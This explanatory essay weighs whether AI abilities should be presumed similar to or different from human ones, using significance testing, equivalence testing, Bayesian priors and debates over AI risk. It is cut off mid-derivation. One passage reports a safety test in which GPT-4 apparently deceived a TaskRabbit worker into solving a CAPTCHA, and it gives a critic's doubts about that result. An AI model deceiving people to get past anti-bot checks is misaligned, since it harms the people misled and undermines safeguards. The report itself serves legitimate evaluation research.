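# Should AI be presumed to differ from humans in ability? The dispute over the default assumption

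## What the two sides presume about AI and human ability

Some people who argue about artificial intelligence assume that an AI system will resemble humans in what it can do, how well, and up to what limit, unless evidence shows otherwise. Others assume that a machine with such a different construction and history will have different abilities, and they want evidence before they accept a match. Either starting assumption is informally called a "null hypothesis", a term from statistics for the claim that a researcher keeps until the data reject it. Here it loosely means the view that a person holds until someone argues them out of it.

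Suppose an AI system does physics as well as a good physicist. Should anyone expect it to reason equally well about moral questions? (Whether it would behave well is a separate question.) Its physics results don't measure moral reasoning, so until someone tests that, the answer has to rest on a default assumption.

An online post of April 2026, *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, sets out two answers for philosophy in general. Williamson, a former Professor of Logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science. Its methods are not starkly different from those of other sciences, and it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. If so, an AI that can do science should be able to do philosophy as well, with many copies working on subproblems in parallel. Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy for years, finds it "suspicious" that the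 same AI methods would happen to work equally well for both. People understand how science makes progress much better than they understand how philosophy does, and on the surface the two proceed differently. The post's author leans towards Dai, without much confidence.

Williamson and Dai disagree about the two subjects. Applying their arguments to AI requires a further assumption, that abilities which go together in people will also go together in AI. Someone could accept all of Williamson's views on philosophy and still reject that assumption. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends it in *Can AI do philosophy?* by analogy with evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, not for correct philosophical beliefs, but it produced a general ability to reason, which led to philosophical knowledge. Developers who aim for general intelligence in machines might get the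 same by-product. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates but below doctoral students in philosophy. The blogger also thinks the analogy could fail, because careful reasoning may only make a set of beliefs coherent without correcting bad starting points.

### Similarity, and three kinds of difference

The presumption of similarity is the default assumption that AI abilities will resemble human ones in level, limits or pattern unless there is evidence otherwise. The presumption of difference is the default assumption that the two will not match. Anyone who departs from a default bears the burden of proof, meaning they must supply the evidence. In this respect a default works much like a prior, the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence in question.

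In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already have general intelligence. Their argument relied on a presumption of similarity between AI and humans. In a passage that appears in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they wrote that people infer one another's understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and should treat artificial systems the same way. They propose three levels of evidence, according to Erika Johnson's account for the university. The first is adequate conversation, the second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery,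 which few humans achieve. The four think that leading models have reached the first two levels.

Chen and his colleagues presume only that good answers are evidence of the same abilities in a machine as in a person. They do not hold that AI works like a human mind, and they list a human-like architecture among the things that general intelligence does not require.

The presumption of difference takes several forms, and people who hold one often reject another.

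The most familiar presumption is one of shortfall, that AI lacks an ability until someone shows that it has it. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a published reply to Chen and his colleagues, calls their symmetry between human minds and language models "fictitious". Engineers designed the models and know their operating principle, the statistical prediction of text, and on his view that principle already explains the behaviour without intelligence. He would want evidence that the known mechanism cannot account for what a system does. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, makes a related point. A quick look is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery grew on a tree, but not once the shopper knows that many people have been manufacturing convincing imitations. Both men are asking whether good behaviour shows intelligence. One could agree with them and still expect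 the machine to get the next physics problem right, so their arguments are less useful for predicting performance than the word "shortfall" suggests.

Other people presume that AI has no reason to stop at the human level. They see that level as one point on a long scale and think it would be a coincidence if machines settled there. In his 2026 post *The Three AI Pills*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz holds that intelligence does not stop anywhere near human ability. He complains that people keep confusing "there is some upper bound" with "we are at or near the upper bound". The first claim is nearly always true, but the second needs its own argument. The exchange over the essay "AI as Normal Technology" includes the same disagreement about limits.

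Some people expect AI to be better than humans at some things and worse at others, without presuming that it will be better or worse overall. The usual word for this unevenness is "jaggedness". In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk to an audience that mostly expected very powerful AI soon, Helen Toner argued that AI's capabilities will remain extremely uneven. *The Shape of AI*, from One Useful Thing, suggests that "supersmart" systems may arrive whose abilities never quite cover the range of human tasks. A reader who replied to Zvi predicted that AI will be superhuman where a computer can generate training data by brute force, as in mathematics and coding, and will progress slowly almost everywhere else.

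All three of these people reject the presumption of similarity but would agree on little else, and they would answer the question about physics and ethics differently. Someone who presumes a shortfall will credit the system with no skill in ethics until it shows some. Someone who thinks the human level is no barrier would find it odd to expect the machine to be "as good" as a human in either subject, since it may soon be far better than the physicist. Someone who applies the rule about training data would guess that ethics lags, because nobody can generate correct answers to moral questions in bulk.

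### How a language model comes by its abilities

Much of the case for difference rests on how developers make and run these systems. A language model is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in layers, with a number called a weight on each connection between them. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the result on. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

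Before training, the network's weights are random and its predictions are worthless. In the first stage of training, the developers run the network over an enormous collection of text and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. The lower the probability the network gave the right token, the larger the penalty, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network predicts text well, and to do so it has to pick up a good deal of grammar, fact and patterns of argument.

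Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic check) scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Mathematics and code suit this stage because a computer can check the result. *Jagged Intelligence*, an unsigned set of online notes by cussid-huaz, attributes to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy the view that models peak where such checks exist and stagnate elsewhere. Vannacci's phrase about predicting text describes the first stage of training well, but it is less accurate for a system that has also been trained at length to get answers right.

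Running a trained model, with its weights fixed, is called inference. The model produces a token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Developers can let it write out long reasoning before it answers. Software called a harness gives the model instructions, tools such as a web browser, and sometimes a store of notes. The notes matter because the model does not permanently learn a new task by doing it. One Useful Thing names this as a major source of jaggedness. Without notes, a model carries nothing over from one task to the next, whereas a new employee who is slow in the first week is usually quicker by the tenth.

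Vannacci is right that this procedure is public knowledge, but the two sides dispute whether it explains the abilities it produces. Bergen, one of the four San Diego academics, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful", and that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

### Four things that "ability" can mean

The dispute arises partly because "ability" has several meanings. It can mean how well a system does one kind of task, or its profile of strengths and weaknesses across many kinds. It can also mean an upper limit, the best that a system of that sort could ever do, or the efficiency with which a system learns, measured by how much practice or data it needs to reach a given level. A machine can match people in one of these senses and differ greatly from them in another.

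A pocket calculator, an example that Chen and his colleagues use themselves, shows that a high level of ability at one task doesn't imply a human-like profile of abilities. It beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Language models are a milder case of the same unevenness. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) reported that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, in the same period as the olympiad results that impress the San Diego authors. The same page cites evidence that a model's success at a task can jump from almost never to almost always within a few years, so figures like this one go out of date quickly. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that some people prefer to judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, and that this preference is closely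 related to their overall view of what AI can do.

Chess illustrates the difference between current ability and its upper limit. Chess programs once played about as well as strong amateurs, and they later surpassed the human champions. A spectator who had assumed that similar ability meant a similar upper limit would have expected the programs to stop improving near the champions' level.

The two sides talk past each other most about the efficiency of learning. In an interview with The Verge (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Human biology has nothing specific to chess, so a person who masters the game must have used a general ability to learn, which would also serve for other tasks. An engineer can give a machine the skill without that ability, by designing it only for chess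 or training it on unlimited data. The worry applies to language models to some extent, because a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs, though the two may end up equally fluent. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year.

That reply is correct about level of skill, but it does not refute Chollet's point. How a system learned is irrelevant to someone who just wants a strong chess partner, but it matters for predicting how the system will do at an unfamiliar task, as the question about physics and ethics requires. Skill at physics is some evidence of skill at ethics if it came from a general capacity to learn, but much weaker evidence if it came from millions of graded physics problems.

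### Which human

"As good as a human" also leaves out which human is meant. The median adult can do very little physics, a working physicist can do a lot, the best living physicist can do more, and a research team with computers and a library can do even more. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of AI that surpasses "almost all humans at almost everything", a standard near the top of the human range in nearly every field at once. Chen and his colleagues set the standard at what an individual person can do, and Chen objects that critics demand a perfection no individual has. Maudlin adds that the human in the comparison should not have a phone.

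Zvi shows that the choice of human benchmark can greatly change the prediction. A common argument holds that even an ideal AI could not out-persuade the best human persuader. Some people replace "the best" with "a typical good" persuader, who is much worse than the best in history, and this makes it a very different prediction. He also points out that a system with no skill beyond the sum of what various humans can do, but working faster and in many copies, would far outperform any single person overall, even if it were only at the human level on each task.

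In the opening case, what the presumption of similarity predicts depends on which humans the AI is presumed to resemble. A good physicist is usually not a good moral philosopher, so if the AI resembles one physicist, it should be roughly as good at ethics as an educated amateur, but if it resembles the community of human experts, it should be an expert in ethics too.

### Optimists and pessimists

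In arguments about AI risk, an optimist thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a pessimist thinks a catastrophe is likely enough to dominate policy. Usage varies, and Coey, for example, calls people optimists when they expect a lot from AI's capabilities. A person's view of the risk is separate from their view of how far or how fast AI will progress. Someone can expect machines to pass every human expert within a few years and still think the risk is low, because they trust developers to keep control of the machines. People who expect AI to level off well short of that can still worry about what terrorists or governments will do with it before then.

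Defaults about risk are also separate from defaults about ability, although people mix them freely. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, written by someone worried about AI, attributes to machine-learning researchers an implicit sense that everything will go well and that nothing need change until there is overwhelming evidence to the contrary. A reader's comment at the blog Astral Codex Ten calls the resulting standoff "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes that the risk is zero until someone demonstrates it, while the other wants a demonstration of safety. That comment is about danger, and no single text seems to have founded the dispute over ability under the name "null hypothesis". A person who presumes that AI will be about as able as people has not yet taken a position on danger. They may be reassured because societies have long experience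 of managing people, or alarmed by the thought of a million tireless copies of one capable person.

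## How a default assumption shapes what the evidence shows

In statistics, a null hypothesis is part of significance testing, which researchers use to judge whether chance could easily explain a result. People who use the term in arguments about AI often repeat a common misunderstanding of the procedure.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI system does some kind of task as well as human experts. Her null hypothesis is that the two have the same long-run success rate. She draws tasks at random, gives them to both the system and the experts, and finds the difference between their scores. She then calculates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold she chose beforehand, usually 5%, she rejects the null hypothesis. Otherwise she doesn't reject it.

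Failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true. The calculation of a p-value assumes that the AI and the experts have equal success rates, so it can't measure how probable that assumption is. A large p-value may mean that the AI and the experts are equally good, or only that the researcher set too few tasks to detect a difference.

### One test, two defaults

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experts and the AI each attempt a separate random sample of 100 tasks. The experts succeed on 70% and the AI on 64%, so the AI is 6 points behind. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would typically vary by chance from one sample to another, is

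√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 100) ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of −6 gives a 95% confidence interval of about −19 to +7 points. The interval contains every true difference that the researcher would not reject at the 5% threshold. Zero is inside it, so she can't reject equality (the p-value is about 0.37). But −15 is inside it too, so she can't reject the claim that the AI is more than 10 points worse.

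The study found no significant difference, but it also did not rule out a large shortfall, so someone who presumes similarity and someone who presumes a shortfall can each truthfully cite it for the view they already held. A study this small was unlikely to settle much. If the AI's true success rate were 6 percentage points lower than the experts', a researcher who tested each on 100 tasks would reject equality only about 15% of the time.

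### Different, but close enough

Now suppose the researcher gives each 1,000 tasks and gets the same percentages. The standard error shrinks to 2.1 points and the 95% interval to about −10.1 to −1.9. Zero is outside the interval, so she rejects equality.

A researcher who finds that an AI and human physicists don't have exactly equal success rates might have guessed that without doing the study. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, argued from 1967 onwards that a null hypothesis of exactly no difference is almost never true, and Jacob Cohen, a psychologist and statistician, made the same objection in the 1990s. Two groups of human physicists from different universities wouldn't have exactly equal success rates either. With enough tasks, a researcher could reject equality between almost any two groups, and the rejection would mostly reflect the size of her sample.

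Meehl noticed that a physicist's theory runs a greater risk of failing as measurements get more precise, because it usually predicts a particular value. A psychologist who predicts only "some difference" runs less risk, because a precise enough study will nearly always find one. Someone who predicts only that AI and humans will differ also runs less risk as measurements improve.

A sensible presumption of similarity must mean that AI and human abilities are close, and whoever holds it has to say how close. In equivalence testing, the researcher does this before looking at the data by choosing a margin, say 10 points, within which she would treat a difference as unimportant. Her null hypothesis is now that the true difference is at least 10 points in either direction, and she needs evidence to reject it. This moves the burden of proof onto whoever claims similarity.

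The standard method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the AI is at least 10 points worse than humans, and the other whether it is at least 10 points better. If the researcher rejects both claims, she declares the AI and humans equivalent. She can do both tests at once by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly inside the 10-point margin, since a 90% interval leaves 5% at each end. The AI can't be both 10 points worse and 10 points better, so her risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%. Drug regulators use this method to decide whether a generic medicine delivers as much of its active ingredient as the original. They usually require the 90% interval for the ratio between the two to lie between 80% and 125%.

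With 1,000 tasks each, the 90% interval runs from about −9.5 to −2.5. The whole interval is below zero, so the AI is worse than the experts, but it is also inside the margin, so the AI is equivalent to them for practical purposes.

The second finding depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the researcher could not declare equivalence from the same data. She cannot choose the margin by statistics alone, because six more failures in every hundred tasks may hardly matter for drafting letters but matter a great deal for reading X-rays. The smaller study could not have shown equivalence even if both groups had scored exactly 70% on their 100 tasks, because the 90% interval would have run from about −10.7 to +10.7, just outside the original margin.

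These intervals account only for chance in which tasks were selected. Deciding whether a score on such tasks reflects an underlying ability requires separate rules of inference.

### The default as a prior

A significance test ends in a verdict, to reject or not to reject, and until the verdict goes against it a default can survive untouched. Treating the default as a prior avoids this, because every piece of evidence then moves it at least a little. The rule for the movement is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

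new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false).

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim.

Imagine two people, Ann and Ben, who disagree about whether an AI system's abilities are similar to human ones, in some sense that they have agreed on. Ann thinks similarity 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1 in favour. Ben thinks it 20% likely, or 1 to 4. Then a result comes in that is four times likelier if the abilities differ than if they are similar. Perhaps the system solves hard geometry problems and fails to count the chairs in a photograph. Both divide their odds by four. Ann goes to 1 to 1, which is 50%, and Ben to 1 to 16, about 6%. Two more independent results of the same strength move them further:

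| Probability of similarity | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 80% | 20% |
| After one result | 50% | 5.9% |
| After two results | 20% | 1.5% |
| After three results | 5.9% | 0.4% |

After one result, they still disagree as much as people commonly do about AI, and neither has made a mistake. After three, both think similarity very unlikely. Ann's odds are still sixteen times Ben's, as they were at every stage, but Ben's are now so low that Ann's are low too. Ann's odds after three results equal Ben's after one, so the difference between their defaults was equivalent to two results of this strength.

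The convergence depends on conditions that real disputes often fail to meet. The prior must not be exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The results must also be independent. If the three results came from tests of much the same puzzle, the first result made the other two likely, and Ann should stay close to 50%. People who count every new benchmark as fresh evidence can become very confident based on a single finding.

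Ann and Ben face a more serious obstacle if they disagree about the likelihood ratio itself. Ann may think that people often make silly mistakes in easy tasks, and that the system's mistake with the chairs looks like one of these. If she thinks the result is four times more likely under *similarity*, she moves up to 94% while Ben moves down to 6%, so the same photograph widens their disagreement. They will also fail to converge if Ann uses "similar" for the level of ability and Ben uses it for the pattern of errors, because they are then estimating different things. Evidence about systems that nobody has built yet is scarce, so conclusions about them depend mostly on the priors.

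A recent exchange about AI risk concerned whether a large disagreement comes from priors or from likelihoods. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built by anything like present methods would kill everyone. The blogger put the chance that AI with the wrong goals will kill or disempower humanity at 2.6%. Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026). The discussion under his post includes an imaginary case in which Yudkowsky starts at 80% and Bentham's Bulldog at 0.2%, and after seeing the same evidence they end at 99% and 5%. Evidence about 25 times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not would produce both changes. On this view, it is pointless to criticise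 someone for their final number, and people should compare their evidence and how strongly each piece counts.

Another reader answered that gaps as wide as 99% against 5% usually do come from how people weigh evidence, even when they call the difference a prior. Suppose someone has had two best friends, one of whom was murdered, and concludes that their own chance of being murdered is 50%. That figure, which they may call their prior, reflects a poor judgement about how much one friend's death shows. The point applies well to the dispute about ability, because few people presume similarity or difference without drawing on what they know of chess programs, chatbots or other people. A "prior" about AI therefore usually reflects some earlier evidence, and it is more productive to ask what that evidence was and how much it counted for than to treat the prior as a matter of taste.

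### Where a prior could come from

One common way to justify a prior is to find a *reference class*, a set of past cases like the new one, and use the frequency in that set. But the new case belongs to many sets, and their frequencies can differ widely. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives two reference classes for the chance that AI will kill humanity. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed humanity, which suggests a chance of about 0%. But about a dozen times, he says, a more intelligent human species has succeeded an earlier one and wiped it out, and using those cases instead gives about 100%. He reports that people on the forum LessWrong call arguing by rival reference classes "reference class tennis".

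Another blog post from the same week, *AI risks* (2023), bases its whole argument on how AI is classified. It lists things that harm people without human involvement, such as smallpox, asteroids and hippos, and things that harm people only when someone uses them badly, such as knives, opiates and grand pianos. The author thinks AI belongs in the second group, because computers had become vastly better at chess and essays without showing any will of their own. A reader who put AI in the first group would reach the opposite conclusion from the same lists.

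People can support either default about ability by choosing a suitable reference class. Machines that reached human level at a board game generally went on to surpass it, which favours presuming difference, but systems that learn by imitating people might resemble them, which favours presuming similarity. A language model belongs to both classes. To choose between them, one has to say which features of a system determine its abilities, and the argument then depends on that claim rather than on the reference class.

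Others appeal to simplicity, on the principle that a claim with fewer independent assumptions deserves a higher prior. "AI is about as able as people" looks simpler than a list of forty tasks on which AI is better or worse. But simplicity favours similarity only for someone who already believes that something like a single general ability to reason underlies all forty tasks in both AI and people. A match on every task then needs only that one assumption. If unrelated processes produced the two sets of skills, the match would require forty separate coincidences, even though the claim is short to state.

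A third method, for someone who knows nothing about the AI, is to treat every possibility as equally likely, a rule that philosophers call the *principle of indifference*. Suppose the experts succeed on 70% of tasks, and every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for the AI. Then the AI has a 30% chance of being better than the experts and a 20% chance of being within 10 percentage points of them. These probabilities depend on how one measures ability.

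The same person could measure ability by error rate and treat a fall from 10% to 1% as equal to a fall from 1% to 0.1%, as engineers often do when they think about reliability. If belief is spread evenly over such steps, from an error rate of 100% down to 0.1%, the experts' 30% error rate is near the bad end of the range. The AI now has about an 83% chance of being better than the experts, and only a 10% chance of being within 10 points of them. These probabilities changed only because the scale did. The human level looks like a natural stopping point on one scale and an arbitrary early point on the other, and a person who claims total ignorance has no grounds for choosing between the scales.

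Splitting the possibilities differently has the same effect. Alexander proposes that someone with total uncertainty about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a 50% probability. That works for a single meaningless statement. But the AI might turn out clearly worse than people, clearly better, or about the same, and these three outcomes can't each have a probability of 50%. A reader of Harms's post makes a related point with a joke about giving an obscure AI blogger a 55% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election. That figure is close to 50% but absurdly overconfident, because almost any reasonable starting point would be far lower.

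Estimates of AI risk also depend on how the outcome is split into stages. Bentham's Bulldog got to 2.6% by multiplying the chances that five separate barriers would fail: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8. Harms objects that dividing an outcome into enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. In his example, humanity has a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, but only about a 37% chance of surviving all hundred. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and catastrophe. Someone indifferent about whether each of four unrelated layers fails would give each a 50% chance, and so expect all four to fail one time in sixteen. Grossi argues that indifference implies a higher risk than it first appears to, because of how the layers in the model relate to one another.

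Some people would rather give no number at all, citing the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where one knows the odds, and uncertainty, where one does not. In a discussion at the Cosmos Institute, one commenter warned that an author's premises can keep a prior from reflecting some information. Another replied, "Do you have a better guess?" and argued that, without a specific objection to the premises, the existing estimate is still the best one. The reply is fair, but a best guess can be very fragile, and anyone who uses one should know that. The ignorant person's 30% from the example about scales became 83% without any new facts.

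The most defensible source for a prior is causal knowledge of the systems. For example, a language model without notes starts every task afresh, so we can predict without a reference class or a scale of ability that it will do badly at a job that takes weeks to learn. Causal knowledge rarely supports one default for everything, because it suggests similarity on some tasks and difference on others. It is also open to correction, since people can be wrong about the mechanisms they cite. But it should count only once, so if Ben's 20% already reflects how training works, he can't cite training again as new evidence against Ann.

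### "There is no proof"

A low prior is easy to confuse with a complaint about missing proof. Bentham's Bulldog objected that the analogies in Yudkowsky and Soares's book were not decisive. Harms replied that inconclusive evidence is "a problem with your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves". A reader found this baffling, because having too little evidence seemed to be a problem with the idea.

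Harms gave an example from before the invention of the telescope, in which someone supports a wild idea with a convoluted philosophical argument. The listener may count the argument as a reason for the idea, or leave it out because it is too weak, but shouldn't count "lack of proof" as a reason against the idea. If they thought the idea 1% likely beforehand and the argument barely moved them, they disbelieve the idea because their prior is low.

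Harms's critic also argued that a book by the leading experts should contain the best arguments for its claim, so a reader who finds nothing convincing in it has reason to doubt the claim. Harms partly agreed. He said missing evidence counts against a hypothesis when the hypothesis would lead one to expect evidence. If someone's argument for doom implied that every AI the size of Claude, Anthropic's model, would be obviously sociopathic, the absence of obvious sociopaths would count against that argument. But he saw no reason why the danger, if real, should already be easy to prove.

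The worked test shows how much this condition matters. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the AI matches the experts and that it is 6 points worse, and then hears only that a study "found no significant difference". With 100 tasks each, researchers would get that result 95% of the time if there were no gap and about 85% of the time if there were one, so the listener's belief in the gap should fall from 50% to 47%. With 1,000 tasks each, researchers would miss the gap only about 18% of the time, so the same result should lower that belief to about 16%. A sceptic could say in both cases that nobody has proved a gap, but only the larger study gives much reason to doubt that there is one.

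So Harms is right that "no proof" is not a reason by itself, and his critic is right that a thorough search that finds nothing is one. People often discuss AI's abilities without asking how thorough the search was. "There is no evidence that AI can reason about ethics" may mean that good tests exist and AI systems failed them, which is strong evidence against the ability. It may also mean that hardly anyone has looked, in which case the speaker is describing a prior and should say where it comes from.

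### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander coined the phrase "safe uncertainty fallacy" for arguing from "we have literally no idea how this will go" to "so it will be fine". He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. Cowen called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine, and concluded that society should press ahead.

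Alexander tests the argument on a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would treat their ignorance of what it will do as a reason to relax. He considers three ways to rescue Cowen's conclusion, two of which estimate the chance of extinction. The first appeals to the low rate at which past events have killed humanity, but this leads to reference class tennis, in which each side picks the past events that support its view. The second lists a hundred things the aliens might do and gives the fatal one a 1% chance. This treats all hundred as equally likely and equally specific, although the list might contain both "they want to study us" and a story about a religion that requires them to hand out gingerbread every 555 galactic years.

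The remaining defense of the default assumption is the rule that a claim without proof counts as false. Alexander compares this to the early days of Covid-19, when he says doctors claimed there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. If someone asked for evidence that it *couldn't* spread, they answered that none was necessary, because that was the null hypothesis. No one had done the study, and the doctors were using a convention for deciding what to publish to predict whether the virus would spread.

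People can commit the same fallacy when arguing about ability. "Nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, so we should expect roughly human abilities" and "nobody can predict it, so we should expect it to leave us far behind" both have the same form as Cowen's argument. Someone who really has no idea should spread their belief widely over both outcomes, and over systems that are very good at some things and very bad at others.

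The best reply on Cowen's behalf uses a part of his argument that is missing from all three of Alexander's versions. Cowen observes that destruction is much easier to describe than the way a society adapts and muddles through, so the longer people reason about an open future, the more pessimistic they become, whatever that future holds. If clever people could compose a persuasive story of ruin about almost any powerful new technology, then such a story about AI is nearly as likely to exist when AI is safe as when it is dangerous, and hearing it should change a listener's estimate of the danger very little.

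That is a respectable argument, and it doesn't infer safety from ignorance. But it depends on having a low prior to stay close to, and others can dispute Cowen's choice of fire and printing as the reference class. It also justifies discounting only stories. A measured result, such as an AI system beating experts at a task, is much harder to produce just by thinking, so Cowen's argument gives no reason to ignore it. For the dispute about ability, this means treating elegant essays about why AI must advance rapidly or must stall with some suspicion, and giving more weight to tests.

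Bates gives a more mathematical reply in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry for an essay contest. It applies to catastrophes that require several things to go wrong in turn, each with a very uncertain probability. As an invented example, suppose there are four independent steps, and each has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening, but nobody knows which. The average chance for each step is 50%, and the average chance that all four happen is about 6%. Yet in 11 of the 16 possible combinations the true risk is below 1%, because two or more of the steps are unlikely. A few very dangerous combinations pull up the average. Using this kind of reasoning, Bates puts the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

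Great uncertainty about the steps can therefore make a fairly safe world the most likely one, which is more reassuring than Alexander's starship example. But someone who has to decide now, without knowing which combination is real, faces the average risk across all of them. In the invented case, that average is 6%, even though the true risk is probably below 1%.

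## When good or bad performance shows ability

A test result is evidence of *performance*, what a system did on that occasion, but the tester usually wants to know about *competence*, the underlying capacity. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a competent student may fail because of nerves. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition can be used without first deciding whether a machine "knows" anything.

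We can usually infer other people's competence from their performance easily, because we know roughly how people pass and fail tests. Someone who presumes that AI is similar will make the same inferences about a machine, but anyone who presumes a difference will ask whether the machine could have passed or failed for reasons that rarely apply to people.

### A shallow success and a misleading failure

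In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The AI company DeepMind built a program that learned to dig a tunnel through the wall, and a widely circulated video said that after 240 minutes of training the program "realizes" that this is the best technique. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in 2018 that it had no idea what a tunnel or a wall was. When researchers tested such programs on games that differed slightly from the ones used in training, their solutions often proved extremely superficial. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) quotes this criticism and adds a later case, in which researchers beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting a basic feature of the game that the programs had failed to learn. The programs still played ordinary games superbly, and their wins were good evidence that they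 would win more such games. But those wins were poor evidence that the programs understood Go as a champion does.

The misleading failure concerns grammar. In "The keys that the man by the doors holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the words between them. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people outperformed language models on difficult sentences of this kind. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those the people had been tested on. According to Millière and Rathkopf, a difference in preparation had been mistaken for a difference in grammatical ability in the original comparison.

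### The case for presuming that AI lacks an ability

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. People became attached to it even when they knew it was a program. The tendency to see a mind behind such behaviour is now called the *ELIZA effect*, and technical training does not remove it. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like descriptions of language models were common, and increasingly so. They think these descriptions are often useful but also lead researchers to assume, for example, that benchmarks written for humans are the right way to evaluate a model.

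A test of GPT-4 shows how the effect can distort a safety evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, reported that GPT-4 had deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that the testers had guided the model heavily, and that it was unclear whether GPT-4 could have the internal states that lying requires. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) argues that safety researchers need to find danger much as doctoral students need to find a statistically significant correlation. Such a motive would be a reason to check how they ran a test, but it would not show that a particular result is wrong.

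If people see minds everywhere, one remedy is to ignore behaviour unless there is a theoretical reason to take it seriously. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model trained only on text lacks *symbol grounding*, the connection between words and the things they refer to. In their thought experiment, a hyperintelligent octopus eavesdrops on messages between two people on islands and learns the patterns well enough to replace one of them. It can keep up idle chat, but when its correspondent needs help with something new, such as a coconut catapult or an encounter with a bear, it doesn't know what the words refer to.

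Marcus holds instead that neural networks cannot represent things in the structured, symbolic form that true generalisation requires, so they do well near their training data and fail on anything really new. Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on text to fail a sufficiently sensitive test, such as running new Java code without a compiler or answering questions about photographs. Many current models can answer questions about photographs, but their developers trained them on images too, so Bender and Koller could accept this without giving up their claim about systems trained only on text.

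### Rushing's formal reply

Rushing, a philosopher, calls the sceptics' rule the *overattribution heuristic*: behaviour is no evidence for a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think that the ability is present or absent. He argues that the rule has an absurd consequence when one writes it in probabilities. Let H be the claim that a system has the ability (say, understanding language), E the claim that it passes a behavioural test, and A the claim that it has the special feature (say, symbol grounding). The rule then has four parts:

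1. P(H | E) = P(H). Taken alone, passing the test does not change the probability of understanding.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If the system has grounding, passing makes understanding more likely.
3. P(H | not-E, not-A) < P(H | not-A). If it lacks grounding, failing makes understanding less likely.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). Among systems that pass, learning that one has grounding makes understanding more likely.

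The derivation starts by splitting the chance of understanding according to whether the feature is present:

P(H | E) = P(H | E, A) × P(A | E) + P(H | E, not-A) × P(not-A | E)

P(H | not-E) = P(H | not-E, A) × P(A | not-E) + P(H | not-E, not-A) × P(not-A | not-E)

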